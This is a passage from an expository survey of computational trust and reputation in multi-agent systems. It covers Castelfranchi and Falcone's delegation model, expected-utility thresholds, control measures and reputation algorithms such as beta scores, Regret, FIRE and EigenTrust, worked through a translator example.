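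Their version has difficulties of its own. The set $D(s)$ comes from the trustee's real dispositions, which a trustor usually cannot observe. Huang and colleagues recognise that the trustor's *expectations* about those dispositions might be more natural, and explain that they chose the simpler definition to avoid having to model expectations about expectations. They also proved that in general no algorithm can decide whether a statement in the logic is true of a given system, and had to find restricted versions in which one can. Still, the logic keeps competence apart from disposition and uses probabilities throughout. (Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, in *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, formalised similar beliefs in a logic of plausible and certain belief.)

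The Bayesian reply therefore succeeds against the strongest reading of the 2000 title. Castelfranchi and Falcone showed that one probability is too little, but not that several would be. They hardly tried to, since their own degrees of credibility are partly probabilities and their formula is about the simplest Bayesian model anyone could write with these variables. Their list of beliefs is still a real contribution, because a Bayesian network has no variables until someone adds them. A program with records of thousands of past jobs might learn which facts about a translator matter. A trustor facing a stranger has no such records, and needs something like the list to know that it should find out about skill, intention, staying power and the state of the network. A Bayesian who accepts the list has accepted most of the theory.

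Castelfranchi and Falcone go further, claiming that a trustor might accept one of the two translators and reject the other even though the overall probability is the same, because agents may differ in how willing they are to delegate when internal trust is weak. A Bayesian who maximises expected gain can agree if the two failures have different costs. For example, a translator that takes the fee and does nothing might also sell the document to a competitor, a risk that a bad connection doesn't carry. If the costs are exactly equal, the Bayesian has to treat the two translators alike. A trustor that still turns down the half-hearted one cares about why it might fail as well as how often, and dividing the probability further will not capture that. The 2000 paper suggests that different personalities or rules of thumb might produce this behaviour, but has no experiment to support the claim.

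## From degree of trust to the decision to accept the risk (1998–2001)

A degree of trust can take any value between 0 and 1, but the trustor must either send the document to the translator or keep it. In 1998 Castelfranchi and Falcone described delegation as a bet and used the degree of trust to work out whether the bet is worth taking. In their theory the degree never reaches 1, so a trustor that delegates always accepts some risk of failure, however much it trusts the trustee.

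### Comparing delegation with acting alone

According to the 2000 paper, a trustor has the right degree of trust for delegating when the risk it accepts in case of failure is smaller than the utility it expects in case of success. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that the full equation, for which they cite a 1999 paper, is more complex because it must also account for other possible delegations and actions.

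Expected utility offers a simple way to include the alternatives. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the trustor's only alternative is to do the work itself, it should delegate when

$$t\,U(D^+) + (1-t)\,U(D^-) \;>\; s\,U(A^+) + (1-s)\,U(A^-)$$

Here $t$ is the degree of trust, read as the probability that delegation succeeds, and $s$ is the trustor's trust in itself. $U(D^+)$ and $U(D^-)$ are the utilities of successful and failed delegation, and $U(A^+)$ and $U(A^-)$ are those of acting alone. Writing $E_A$ for the whole right-hand side and solving for $t$ gives the trust that the trustor needs:

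$$t > \frac{E_A - U(D^-)}{U(D^+) - U(D^-)}$$

Suppose the trustor's own translation succeeds with probability 0.6. A success is worth 8, because even the trustor's best work reads badly, and a failure is worth −2 because of the wasted time. A good translation from the translator is worth 10 after the fee. A bad one is worth −20, because the trustor cannot check the text and may pass it on with the errors.

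$$E_A = 0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times (-2) = 4$$

$$10t - 20(1-t) > 4 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t > \frac{24}{30} = 0.8$$

If the document is a contract and a bad translation causes a loss of 100, the trustor needs $t > 104/110$, or about 0.945. A degree of trust of 0.9, which is enough for the first document, is therefore too low for the contract.

The alternative matters here. Taken literally, the verbal rule requires only that $10t$ exceed $20(1-t)$, which is true when trust is above two-thirds. When trust is between two-thirds and 0.8, delegating is better than leaving the document untranslated but worse than using the trustor's own clumsy translation.

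A trustor with a better alternative needs more trust to delegate. With the payoffs of the first document, the requirement is $s/3 + 0.6$, so a trustor that is certain to fail on its own still needs trust above 0.6, and one that is certain to succeed needs about 0.933. The second trustor may sensibly delegate to an agent it trusts less than itself, because a good translation is worth 10 if the specialist does it and only 8 if the trustor does.

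These thresholds are hard to reach because the degree of trust is a product of several beliefs. To reach 0.8, a trustor would have to be almost 95% sure of each of the translator's opportunity, ability, intention and persistence, and to reach 0.945, nearly 99% sure. The half-hearted translator and the badly connected one, both at 0.486, fall far short. Each rises to 0.81, just above the lower threshold, if the trustor removes the main weakness. Delegation then has an expected utility of 4.3, compared with 4 for acting alone, so the bonus or the second network line is worth paying for only if it costs less than 0.3.

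The inequality also shows something odd in the list of seven beliefs. The weak form of the dependence belief is that relying on the translator is better than not relying on it. A trustor needs its degree of trust to reach that conclusion through the comparison, so the belief can hardly also be one of the comparison's premises.

Designers often use a simpler rule, a fixed cut-off on the trust value. PosoMAS's *Task*, an instruction sheet for designers of multi-agent systems, recommends this for many yes-or-no decisions but says that determining the cut-off can be "non-trivial". The inequality gives a cut-off for each job, if someone can supply the utilities. Economists and computer scientists still use the same comparison as a standard. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) uses it as a benchmark for how people would rationally delegate to AI systems, while noting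 that neither people nor neural networks reliably behave that way.

### Deutsch's restriction

The trust that a trustor needs rises with the possible loss. In the next table, only the loss changes. As in the translation case, success is worth 10 and acting alone is worth 4.

| Loss if delegation fails | Trust needed to delegate | Does the loss exceed the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.600 | no |
| 10 | 0.700 | no |
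| 20 | 0.800 | yes |
| 50 | 0.900 | yes |
| 100 | 0.945 | yes |

Morton Deutsch would have applied the word "trust" only to the last three rows. In his 1958 definition, which Castelfranchi and Falcone quote, trust is an expectation that a person acts on, and the possible harm must exceed the possible good, as in the 1962 version. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann set a similar condition. According to *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust* (2011), he held that trust is possible only where the damage "may be greater than the advantage you seek".

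The table shows no qualitative change between a loss of 10 and a loss of 20, which supports Castelfranchi and Falcone's complaint that the restriction is arbitrary. They also raise a dilemma about what counts as a loss. Any failed action wastes the time and money that went into it. If missing the goal also counts as a loss, equal to the goal's value, then the total loss from any failure is greater than the gain from success. Deutsch's condition then holds for all actions and restricts nothing. He must therefore have meant situations in which failure damages some *further* goal, as when a bad translation embarrasses the trustor in front of a client.

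Deutsch modeled such situations with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player who cooperates while the other defects ends up worse off than if both had defected. A rational player who cares only about the score of a single round should therefore defect, and Castelfranchi and Falcone read Deutsch as saying that anyone who cooperates must be acting on trust rather than making a rational decision.

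They reply that if trusting were never rational, it would be hard to say what it means for trust to be insufficient. The table includes a case where trusting is rational. With a loss of 20 and a degree of trust of 0.9, the situation meets Deutsch's condition, and delegating has an expected utility of 7, compared with 4 for acting alone. A loss larger than the gain makes trust more noticeable, and perhaps more interesting to a psychologist, but it doesn't make the decision irrational. The Prisoner's Dilemma is hard because defecting gives a player a better outcome whatever the other player does. The trustor has no such option, because if it doesn't delegate, it gets its own bad translation.

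### A limit on acceptable damage

Castelfranchi and Falcone did not leave the decision to the inequality alone. They thought that a trustor, human or artificial, should sometimes look at one quantity in isolation. If the damage from failure is too great, the trustor should refuse to delegate, however improbable the failure and however large the possible gain. Their model therefore includes a threshold of acceptable damage, which can differ from one agent to another. The trustor delegates only if it passes both tests:

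$$t > \frac{E_A - U(D^-)}{U(D^+) - U(D^-)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -U(D^-) \le L_{\max}$$

A limit $L_{\max}$ of 50 does not change the decision about the first document, because its possible loss is 20. The contract's possible loss is 100, so no degree of trust is enough to delegate it. A trustor with a degree of trust of 0.9999 would expect nearly 10 from delegating, but would still translate the contract itself, with an expected value of 4.

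The damage threshold is different from caution in expected utility theory. A cautious agent can give large losses extra weight, which raises the trust it needs. Under the theory's continuity axiom, though, if an agent prefers a good translation to its own, and its own to a disaster, the gamble must be worth taking at some chance of the good translation short of certainty. The damage threshold violates this axiom. Giving large losses infinite negative utility would not solve this, because every option with any chance of such a loss would then be equally bad, whether the chance was one in two or one in a million.

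A strict limit on damage can make a trustor reject what seems the better option. Suppose one translator fails nine times in a hundred, with a loss of 49 each time, while another fails once in a million jobs, with a loss of 51. Success is worth 10 with either. If the limit lies between 49 and 51, the trustor accepts the first translator, with an expected utility of 4.69, and rejects the second, with an expected utility of almost 10. People who cross a road to buy a newspaper accept a tiny chance of a loss far greater than the newspaper's value, and a strict limit on damage would rule out the trip.

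It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each delegation or to their total. A trustor that delegates three documents separately, with a possible loss of 20 on each, risks losing 60 in all, but it would refuse a single document that carried the same risk. The limit also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, for example if the trustor could lose more than 50 whether it delegates the contract or translates it itself.

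Castelfranchi and Falcone say little in defence of the threshold beyond observing that a danger may strike an agent as an "intolerable risk". A better argument is that failure could ruin the trustor. If it has only 50 in reserve, losing 100 puts it out of business, and it also loses everything it would have earned later. An agent with a degree of trust of 0.99 that took this bet a hundred times would have only a 37% chance of avoiding ruin. However, this shows that the loss was underestimated, and expected utility theory can include the lost earnings. If the trustor expected to translate another thousand documents by itself, at 4 each, then failure really costs about 4,100, and the trust it needs is about 0.9985. That is much higher than 0.945, but a good enough translator could still meet it.

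A more persuasive argument is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well. To show with 95% confidence that a translator succeeds more than 94.5% of the time, a trustor needs a run of 54 jobs without a failure. If failure costs 10,000, the required trust is 0.9994, and the run must be about 5,000 jobs long. Few agents in an open system will have seen a run close to that length. A trustor that believes it has passed such a threshold is mostly relying on its own optimism, and a fixed limit stops it from acting on that belief. But by this argument, the limit should rise as the record grows. The argument doesn't justify refusing a contract with a possible loss of 100 to a translator with a flawless record of several hundred similar contracts.

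The record may also mislead because a translator that has handled fifty leaflets honestly may have been waiting for a document worth selling. The chance that it intends to do the job properly then depends on how much it could gain by cheating, and small jobs provide no evidence about large ones. If a trustor cannot model that temptation, a limit on damage is a crude but sensible protection, and this is probably the best argument for the threshold in a marketplace full of strangers.

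None of this justifies setting the threshold at 50 rather than 40 or 60. A trust of 0.9 is enough to accept a loss of 50, but no degree of trust is enough to accept a loss of 51. Castelfranchi and Falcone had objected that Deutsch made the relation between risk and trust discontinuous, and their own threshold introduces a similar jump. The two jumps are not quite equivalent, because Deutsch's is in the meaning of the word "trust", while theirs is in a particular agent's policy, which its owner can change. But a designer who includes the threshold should treat it as a safeguard against bad estimates, not as part of the meaning of trust.

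### Rational trust, and too much or too little of it

Castelfranchi and Falcone assess the rationality of the attitude and the decision separately. The attitude is rational when the trustor's beliefs about the trustee rest on good evidence and sound inference. The trustor need not reason explicitly, and may have learnt from repeated experience that the translator delivers. The decision is rational when it rests on such an attitude and the degree of trust is high enough for the risk.

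They state this last condition as the degree of trust having to exceed the perceived risk. That would not work as a formula, because it compares a probability with something that depends on the size of the loss. If "risk" meant the probability of failure, any trust above 0.5 would be enough, even for the contract, so the inequality is the more sensible reading.

Part of a trustor's confidence may have no evidence behind it. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this part faith, which they describe as trust held without needing or seeking evidence, and it still counts towards the decision. If a trustor's degree of trust is 0.85 but its evidence supports only 0.7, it will delegate the first document because 0.85 is above the threshold of 0.8. If 0.7 is the correct figure, the trustor can expect 1 from the translator, compared with 4 from doing the work itself.

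People say that someone trusts too much in three different situations, and Castelfranchi and Falcone count only two of them as over-confidence.

The trustor may overrate the trustee. If it believes that the translator succeeds 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%, it expects a utility of 7 but gets −2 on average. Or the trustor may judge the translator correctly but take a bad bet, for instance by delegating the first document with a degree of trust of 0.7. This is irrational if the payoffs are utilities, which already reflect how the trustor feels about risk, because the trustor is then acting against its own valuations. If the payoffs are sums of money, the trustor may simply enjoy gambling, and the theory needs a further standard to count that as "too much".

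In the remaining situation, which is almost the reverse of over-confidence, the trustor has collected more evidence in the translator's favour than it needed. It could have sent the document when its well-founded degree of trust was 0.9, but it kept asking for references until it reached 0.95. Its trust is sound, and only the references after 0.9 were a waste. Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule is to stop looking when the resources needed to collect more evidence seem likely to outweigh its contribution to a rational decision.

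That contribution depends on whether the evidence could change what the trustor does. Suppose the trustor's degree of trust is 0.75 because the translator is equally likely to be an expert, who succeeds 95% of the time, or a mediocre one, who succeeds 55% of the time. Without more information, the trustor does the work itself and expects a utility of 4. If a reference could reveal which kind of translator it is, the trustor would delegate to the expert for 8.5 and otherwise do the work itself for 4. Its expected utility would rise to 6.25, so the reference is worth up to 2.25. If the two success rates were 85% and 95%, the trustor would delegate in either case, and the reference would be worth nothing.

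Over-confidence does practical harm besides leading a trustor to take bad risks. A trustor that is too sure of a translator checks its work less and notices problems later, when they are harder to repair. The trustor may also delegate too openly, leaving the translator to make choices and plans that are beyond its abilities.

Too little trust does harm that is harder to see. The trustor passes over good partners or demands too much proof before delegating. When it does delegate, it supervises so closely that it wastes its own time and causes conflict. It may also specify the task in so much detail that the translator can't use its own competence and local knowledge. For example, a translator that specializes in contract law can make little use of its expertise if it must follow a glossary written by a customer that doesn't know the subject.

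*Trust in ICT 2017*, published by the International Telecommunication Union, explains that Griffiths and colleagues use "untrust" for trust that exists but is insufficient for delegating. In the translation case, a trustor at 0.75 is in this position. If the translator actually succeeds 90% of the time, the trustor gives up 3 units of utility on every document it keeps, and it may never find out. An over-confident trustor can correct its opinion when translations fail, but a trustor that never delegates gets no new evidence of its own. Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how this can paralyse a whole system when agents come and go quickly, because agents without evidence don't interact and so gather none.

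### Control and contracts

A trustor whose trust is too low to accept the risk can try to reduce the risk. In *Trust and control*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) distinguish two ways to do this. Influencing control aims to prevent mistakes and violations, for example by telling the translator that somebody will check its work. This changes the probability of success in the inequality. Safety control aims to prevent damage once a mistake has happened, for example by having a proofreader catch the errors before the client sees them, which changes the cost of failure.

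Suppose the trustor's degree of trust is 0.78, so that delegating the first document has an expected utility of 3.4 and the trustor would rather do the work itself. Announcing checks reduces its utility by 1, whatever the result. If the prospect of checks makes the translator more careful and raises the degree of trust to 0.88, the expected utility becomes 5.4, and the trustor delegates. But if the translator resents the supervision and the degree of trust drops to 0.7, the expected utility falls to zero, which is worse than without checks. Castelfranchi and Falcone conclude that control can either increase or decrease trust.

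Being trusted may affect the translator. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) ask in *The socio-cognitive dynamics of trust* whether trust creates trust. If receiving the document would raise this translator's chance of success from 0.78 to 0.82, the trustor should use 0.82 and delegate, because the relevant probability is the one that will hold after the decision.

Safety control matters most when the possible loss is large. If a perfect proofreader cuts the loss on a bad contract from 100 to 20, the trust the trustor needs falls from 0.945 to 0.8, before counting the proofreader's fee. The possible loss also falls below the damage threshold of 50, which no improvement in the translator could have achieved. A proofreader that catches nine bad translations in ten reduces the average loss from failure to 28 and the required trust to about 0.84, but a loss of 100 remains possible, so a strict damage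 threshold still forbids delegation. To make any use of real safeguards, the designer has to decide how improbable a loss must be before the trustor may ignore it, even though the threshold was supposed to work without probabilities.

People seem to care whether they can stop a bad result before it does harm. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five tasks. They trusted it most (an average rating of 3.95) and least wanted to approve its actions (2.50) when it made a recommendation, which they were free to reject. When it drafted an email, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish for approval rose to 4.65, though the study presented both tasks as having moderate stakes. This pattern fits a demand for safety control over irreversible actions, but the students may also have thought the agent more likely to get the email wrong.

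A contract that makes payment depend on the result is a form of influencing control. Burnett and colleagues model a trustee that chooses between high and low effort, and a trustor that compares the expected utility of delegating with what it gets by abstaining. The trustor looks for the cheapest contract under which the trustee earns more from high effort than from low effort, and at least as much as it would by refusing the job.

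In one of their simulated populations, trustees succeed on average 90% of the time with high effort and 60% with low effort. At these rates, delegating the first document is worth 7 if the translator tries hard and −2 if it does not. Suppose the extra effort costs the translator 0.6 and the ordinary fee already covers the rest of its work. Without a bonus, it has no reason to try hard. With a bonus paid on success, trying hard increases its expected income by 0.3 of the bonus, so any bonus above 2 is enough. The trustor then gets about 8 from a success, for an expected utility of about 5.2, and delegates. The bonus raises the trust that the trustor needs from 0.8 to about 0.857, because success is now worth less to it, but it raises the chance of success by much more, from 0.6 to 0.9.

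The contract affects only the translator's willingness, so it would not help with the conscientious translator who has a poor connection. Burnett and colleagues isolate the effect of effort by distinguishing a trustee's overall chance of success from its chance at a given level of effort.

Their trustor can also pay to observe the effort directly. It then pays for effort instead of results and learns about the translator for next time. Monitoring is worth its cost only if what the trustor learns could improve its next decision by more than that cost. In simulations of a fast-changing population, Burnett and colleagues found that combining trust and control could help even when the controls were expensive.

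The trustor may be able to offer a smaller bonus if it will report the outcome to other agents. A translator that does badly can then expect less from its next customer, and Burnett and colleagues deduct this expected loss from the bonus. The deduction is zero when the trustor and the translator are the only agents in the group, because the trustor has nobody else to hire and the translator can do poor work without losing its place.

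## Reputation as a computed score and as shared talk (1999–2007)

A customer's report gives a translator a reason to work well only if it reaches the translator's next customers. In a small trade, customers hear such reports in conversation. Members of an online community are often unrelated and may never have met, as Zacharia (1999) observed in *Collaborative Reputation Mechanisms for Online Communities*, so engineers built reputation systems to pass the reports on. While engineers refined how the scores were calculated, Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci, two researchers at Italy's National Research Council, argued that a reputation is what people say about someone, whether or not they believe it.

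### eBay's running sum

The auction site eBay used the simplest method. After a sale, the buyer and seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1, and the site added up the ratings each user had received over the previous six months. A translator with 18 positive ratings and 2 negative ones in that time would have a score of 16.

The sum gives a poor picture of the translator, though Jøsang grants in *Trust and Reputation Systems* that anyone can understand it. The score would still be 16 if the translator had 116 good reports and 100 bad ones. A translator that fails one job in four, with 75 good reports and 25 bad ones, scores 50 and so ranks above a flawless one with fewer than 50 reports. A trustor also can't use the score to calculate expected utility, which requires a probability. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*,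 add that eBay's users had to read one another's written comments to learn anything more, which is impractical for a program that must decide by itself.

### The beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, replaced the sum with an estimate of a probability. Suppose the translator succeeds at some constant but unknown rate $p$. Before any reports arrive, the system treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each good report then makes high values more plausible, and each bad report makes low values more plausible. After $r$ good and $s$ bad reports, the plausibility of each value is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$. Statisticians call this a beta distribution, and its mean is the score:

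$$E(p) = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

A translator with 18 good reports and 2 bad ones scores 19/22, or about 0.864. A translator with no reports scores 0.5, and a single good report raises this only to 2/3, so one friendly customer cannot produce a perfect score.

Jøsang and Ismail also rescale the score to run from −1 to 1, which turns the formula into $(r-s)/(r+s+2)$. The numerator is eBay's sum, and the denominator is the number of reports plus two. The translator with 20 reports scores 0.727, and the one with 216 scores 0.073.

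A trustor can use 0.864 in its decision. The score is above the 0.8 it needed for its first document and below the 0.945 it needed for the contract. But the score does not show how much evidence supports it. A translator with 189 good reports and 29 bad ones also scores 0.864. For one delegation, a trustor that maximises expected utility needs only the mean, so it should treat the two translators alike. The longer record still supports the mean more firmly. The chance that the true success rate is below 0.8 is about 18% for the translator with 20 reports and under 1% for the one with 218. Two more bad reports would reduce the first translator's score to 0.792, below the threshold, and the second's only to 0.856.

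To pool the experience of many customers, the system adds up their good and bad reports, on the assumption that nobody's report counts twice. A customer can divide a report, marking a passable translation as half good and half bad, and the designer can give more weight to reports on expensive jobs. The system can also discount reports from raters with weak records. If a rater has received $R$ good reports and $S$ bad ones, a single good report from that rater counts as

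$$\frac{2R}{3(S+2)+2R}$$

of a full one. That is 0.75 for a rater with 18 good and 2 bad reports, 0.29 for one with three of each, and nothing for a newcomer. The discount uses a rater's record in its own dealings as evidence of its honesty about others, although an excellent translator may well slander its rivals.

The formula also assumes that the success rate stays constant. For agents that change, Jøsang and Ismail introduce a forgetting factor $\lambda$. The system multiplies the old totals by $\lambda$ before adding each new report. With $\lambda = 0.9$, 18 good reports followed by 2 bad ones give a score of 0.731, while 2 bad reports followed by 18 good ones give 0.881. Without forgetting, both sequences give 0.864. Forgetting also limits how high a score can go. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the total of good reports cannot exceed $1/(1-\lambda) = 10$, so no score can exceed 11/12, or about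 0.917, and even a translator with ten thousand flawless jobs would fall short of the 0.945 that the contract requires.

### More than two grades

Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, extended the method to any number of rating levels. If $R(i)$ is the number of reports at level $i$ and there are $k$ levels, the estimated chance that the next report will be at level $i$ is

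$$S(i) = \frac{R(i) + 2/k}{2 + \sum_j R(j)}$$

With two levels, this is the beta formula. The 2 lets reports change the estimate quickly even when there are many levels. Starting from a uniform distribution over all $k$ levels would require replacing it with $k$. On a scale with 100 levels, a hundred identical reports would then raise the estimate for the reported level only to about one half.

Suppose there are five levels, from mediocre at the bottom to excellent at the top, and two translators with ten reports each. The steady translator's reports are all average, so the estimate for "average" is 10.4/12, or about 0.87. The erratic translator has five reports at the bottom and five at the top, so each of those levels gets an estimate of 0.45. A trustor that only needs a readable leaflet should prefer the steady translator, while one that needs excellent work and can discard a bad attempt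 should prefer the erratic one. If the marketplace condenses the five estimates into one figure between 0 and 1, both translators score 0.5.

The system can also start newcomers at the community average instead of at an even chance. That average at least comes from experience with other translators in the same market, whereas Marsh's agents judged strangers by their own general disposition to trust.

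None of these refinements records why a job failed, so Castelfranchi and Falcone's half-hearted translator and their badly connected one would end up with the same score after enough reports.

### Regret and FIRE

The Regret system computes reputation from each agent's point of view. In the 2001 version, which Sabater and Sierra describe in *REGRET*, an agent stores each rating, from −1 to 1, with the time and the aspect of the job it covers. The agent averages the ratings for each aspect, giving more weight to recent ones, and then combines the aspects according to its own priorities. Sabater and Sierra's example of a good seller gives product quality a weight of 0.6, and price and delivery date 0.2 each. With those weights, a translator rated 0.9 for quality, 0.5 for price and −0.5 for delivery would score 0.54. A trustor in a hurry, who gives delivery 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, would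 score the same translator −0.02. Regret thus keeps some information about the task that eBay's sum loses, and a low delivery rating helps narrow down the cause of a failure.

A trustor with little experience of the translator can also draw on its dealings with others in the translator's group, such as translators at the same agency. It can add what members of its own group think of the translator and of the agency. A weighted sum combines all of this, so a translator's reputation depends partly on that of its colleagues.

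Regret attaches a measure of reliability to each reputation. One component, $N$, increases with the number of ratings $n$ until it reaches 1 at some number $m$ that the designer chooses. The other, $D$, decreases as the ratings $W_i$ spread out around the reputation value $R$:

$$N = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi n}{2m}\right), \qquad D = 1 - \sum_i \rho_i\,|W_i - R|, \qquad \text{reliability} = (1-\mu)N + \mu D$$

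Here $\rho_i$ is the weight of each rating, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two components. With $m = 10$, $\mu = 0.5$ and equal weights, ten ratings of 0 have a reliability of 1, while five ratings of +1 and five of −1 have a reliability of 0.5. The reputation is 0 in both cases, but the difference in reliability distinguishes the steady translator from the erratic one.

But the reliability measure does not separate uncertainty about the translator from inconsistency in the translator. After five hundred ratings of +1 and five hundred of −1, a trustor knows very precisely that the odds are even, yet the reliability is still 0.5. A single rating gets about 0.58, because there are no other ratings for it to differ from.

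To test how Regret responds when a seller's conduct changes, Sabater and Sierra simulated a seller that built up a reputation of 2,400 out of 3,000 over 66 sales and then performed at a level of 720 for the next 134. Regret adjusted quickly because it counted only the latest 20 ratings in this test. The comparison method, used by Amazon's auction site, could not adjust as quickly because it averaged all the ratings. The average of 66 ratings at 2,400 and 134 at 720 is about 1,274, well above the seller's new level.

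The later version of Regret adds witness reports and an analysis of social relations. In the simulated markets Sabater built to test it, agents that compete for the same resources tend to hide information or lie to one another, while cooperating agents share information honestly. A trustor that knew about such relations could discount a rival's complaint about the translator. Huynh and colleagues object that Regret lacks a method for agents to discover these relations.

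Their own model, FIRE, draws on four sources. Three are the trustor's direct experience, reports from witnesses, and rules about roles, such as a rule that agents with the same owner are honest with each other. The fourth is references that the translator collects from earlier customers and shows to the trustor. References help a trustor that has just arrived and knows no witnesses, but the translator has an incentive to choose favorable ones. If it shows its 18 good reports and withholds the 2 bad ones, the beta formula gives 19/20, or 0.95, which would be enough for the contract.

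FIRE also corrects two details of Regret. It multiplies the components of reliability instead of adding them, so agreement among ratings cannot make up for having too few of them. It also bases a rating's weight on its age, whereas Sabater and Sierra's sample formula divides the time of the rating by the present time. Under that formula, a rating from day 1 of a market weighs 0.09 on day 11, but a rating from day 1,000 weighs 0.99 on day 1,010, although both are ten days old. In Huynh and colleagues' formula, the weight shrinks exponentially with age, for instance by half every five days.

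Huynh and colleagues follow Gambetta in defining trust as a subjective probability. Their model, FIRE, instead computes the rating that the trustor can expect to give, from −1 to 1, which is a forecast of satisfaction and not a probability. FIRE also assumes that witnesses will share their ratings willingly and honestly. Huynh and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for an open system, but make it to test the rest of the model.

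### EigenTrust

File-sharing networks had no central server to collect ratings, and malicious members could flood them with fake files. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed to weight each rater by its own standing, and to work out that standing from everyone else's ratings. Each member, or peer, subtracts its unsatisfactory downloads from another peer from its satisfactory ones. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the result, peer $i$'s normalised trust in peer $j$ is

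$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$

Every peer thus has one unit of trust to share out, and cannot promote a friend by awarding it a million points. The network then computes a global value for each peer by repeating

$$\mathbf{t}^{(n+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{t}^{(n)} + a\,\mathbf{p}$$

until the values settle. The matrix $C$ contains all the $c_{ij}$, so in each round every peer passes on its current trust in proportion to its opinions. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ represents a few peers that the designers trust from the outset, such as the founders of the network, and $a$ is the share of trust that returns to them in every round.

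A network of four peers shows why this share matters. A founder gives all its trust to an honest peer, which gives 90% back to the founder and 10% to a cheat that once sent it a good file. The cheat and an accomplice give all their trust to each other. If $a$ is zero, trust passes to this pair and never returns, so the pair eventually holds all of it. If only the founder is trusted from the outset, the pair eventually holds about 30% when $a$ is 0.1 and about 15% when $a$ is 0.2.

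EigenTrust kept fake downloads to around 10% in simulations where malicious peers acted independently and made up as much as 70% of the network. Honest peers' mistakes explain much of that 10%, since they made 5% of downloads fake even when no malicious peers were present.

The trust values in Kamvar and colleagues' system are relative. They add up to 1, so in a network of 1,000 peers the average is 0.001 whether the peers are all excellent or all mediocre, and a trustor cannot compare such a value with a threshold of 0.8. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that normalised trust is zero both for a peer that has behaved badly and for one that the rater has never dealt with. They assume that peers who supply good files report honestly, and the beta system's discount likewise assumes that agents who perform well give honest reports.

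In the simulations, always downloading from the most trusted peer overloaded that peer. Kamvar and colleagues therefore have users choose sources at random in proportion to their trust values, with a 10% chance of choosing a peer whose value is zero so that newcomers can earn trust.

| Score | What it measures | Whose experience it holds | Task | Cause of failure | Change of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
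| eBay's sum | Good reports minus bad | All trading partners, over six months | Lost | Lost, except in comments | Slow to show in a large total |
| Beta score | Chance that the next report is good | All raters, with optional discounts | Lost | Lost | Kept only with forgetting |
| Regret | Expected rating, by aspect | The trustor, its group and witnesses | Partly kept | Hinted at by the aspect | Recent ratings weigh more |
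| FIRE | Expected rating, by aspect | The trustor, witnesses and referees | Partly kept | Hinted at by the aspect | Recent ratings weigh more |
| EigenTrust | Share of the network's trust | All peers, weighted by standing | Lost | Lost | Old downloads keep full weight |

### Why a score may mislead

All these scores depend on what raters choose to report, and customers who cannot check a translation may praise it only for arriving on time and reading smoothly.

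Others rate dishonestly. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales first. Ordinary users also have reasons not to be frank. Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite findings that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, which suggests that users returned favours and retaliated.

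A bad score also has little effect if its owner can discard it. A translator with 2 good reports and 18 bad ones has a beta score of 0.136, and can return to 0.5 by registering under a new name. Jøsang and Ismail assume that agents cannot change identity. Zacharia's system, Sporas, removes the incentive by starting newcomers at the lowest possible value, but this also penalises honest newcomers.

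### Image and reputation

*Reputation in Artificial Societies* (Conte and Paolucci, 2002) began with the beliefs people hold about one another's standing. An image is an agent's own evaluation of another, for example the trustor's belief that the translator is careful. A reputation is a belief about what people say, for example that publishers say the translator is careful. *Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006) set out the steps between image and reputation.

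The trustor may believe that a law firm and a bookshop both consider the translator careful. This is a shared evaluation, and the trustor knows who holds it. The trustor may instead believe that both would confirm only that people call the translator careful, and that they may privately disagree. Sabater and colleagues call this a shared voice. Finally, the trustor may no longer know who would confirm this and believe only that people in the trade say it. The translator then has a reputation in the full sense.

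An agent that hears such talk can therefore accept that the talk exists without believing it. It has to decide separately whether to believe the evaluation, act on it, and repeat it. A customer who has had only good work from the translator may still sincerely tell a colleague that people call it careless. The customer takes responsibility for the claim that people say this, but not for the claim that the translator is careless. A liar can exploit this by presenting a slander as a rumour rather than as a personal opinion. A reputation can thus spread through a population in which most people think it undeserved. If ten customers have all had good work and all repeat the same rumour, a beta score based on their experience would be 11/12, but the translator's reputation would be bad.

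Sabater and colleagues think this loose commitment keeps information circulating. Circulation would soon stop if agents passed on only evaluations they had adopted as their own, and agents who adopted everything they heard would no longer judge for themselves.

The engineers wanted to keep such talk out. Jøsang requires agents to base their referrals on first-hand experience, because otherwise one event could be counted several times as different agents repeat it. Suppose the translator has its 18 good reports and 2 bad ones, and five agents then tell the trustor that people call it careless. Counting this as five bad reports lowers the score to 19/27, or about 0.704. If all five heard the story from one disappointed customer, it should count once at most, and the score is 19/23, or about 0.826. The trustor's decision about the first document depends on which score is right, but the trustor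 can't find out if the talk has no identifiable sources. The engineers' rule is sensible for predicting the quality of the next translation, but less useful for predicting whether anyone will hire the translator, since customers may act on the talk.

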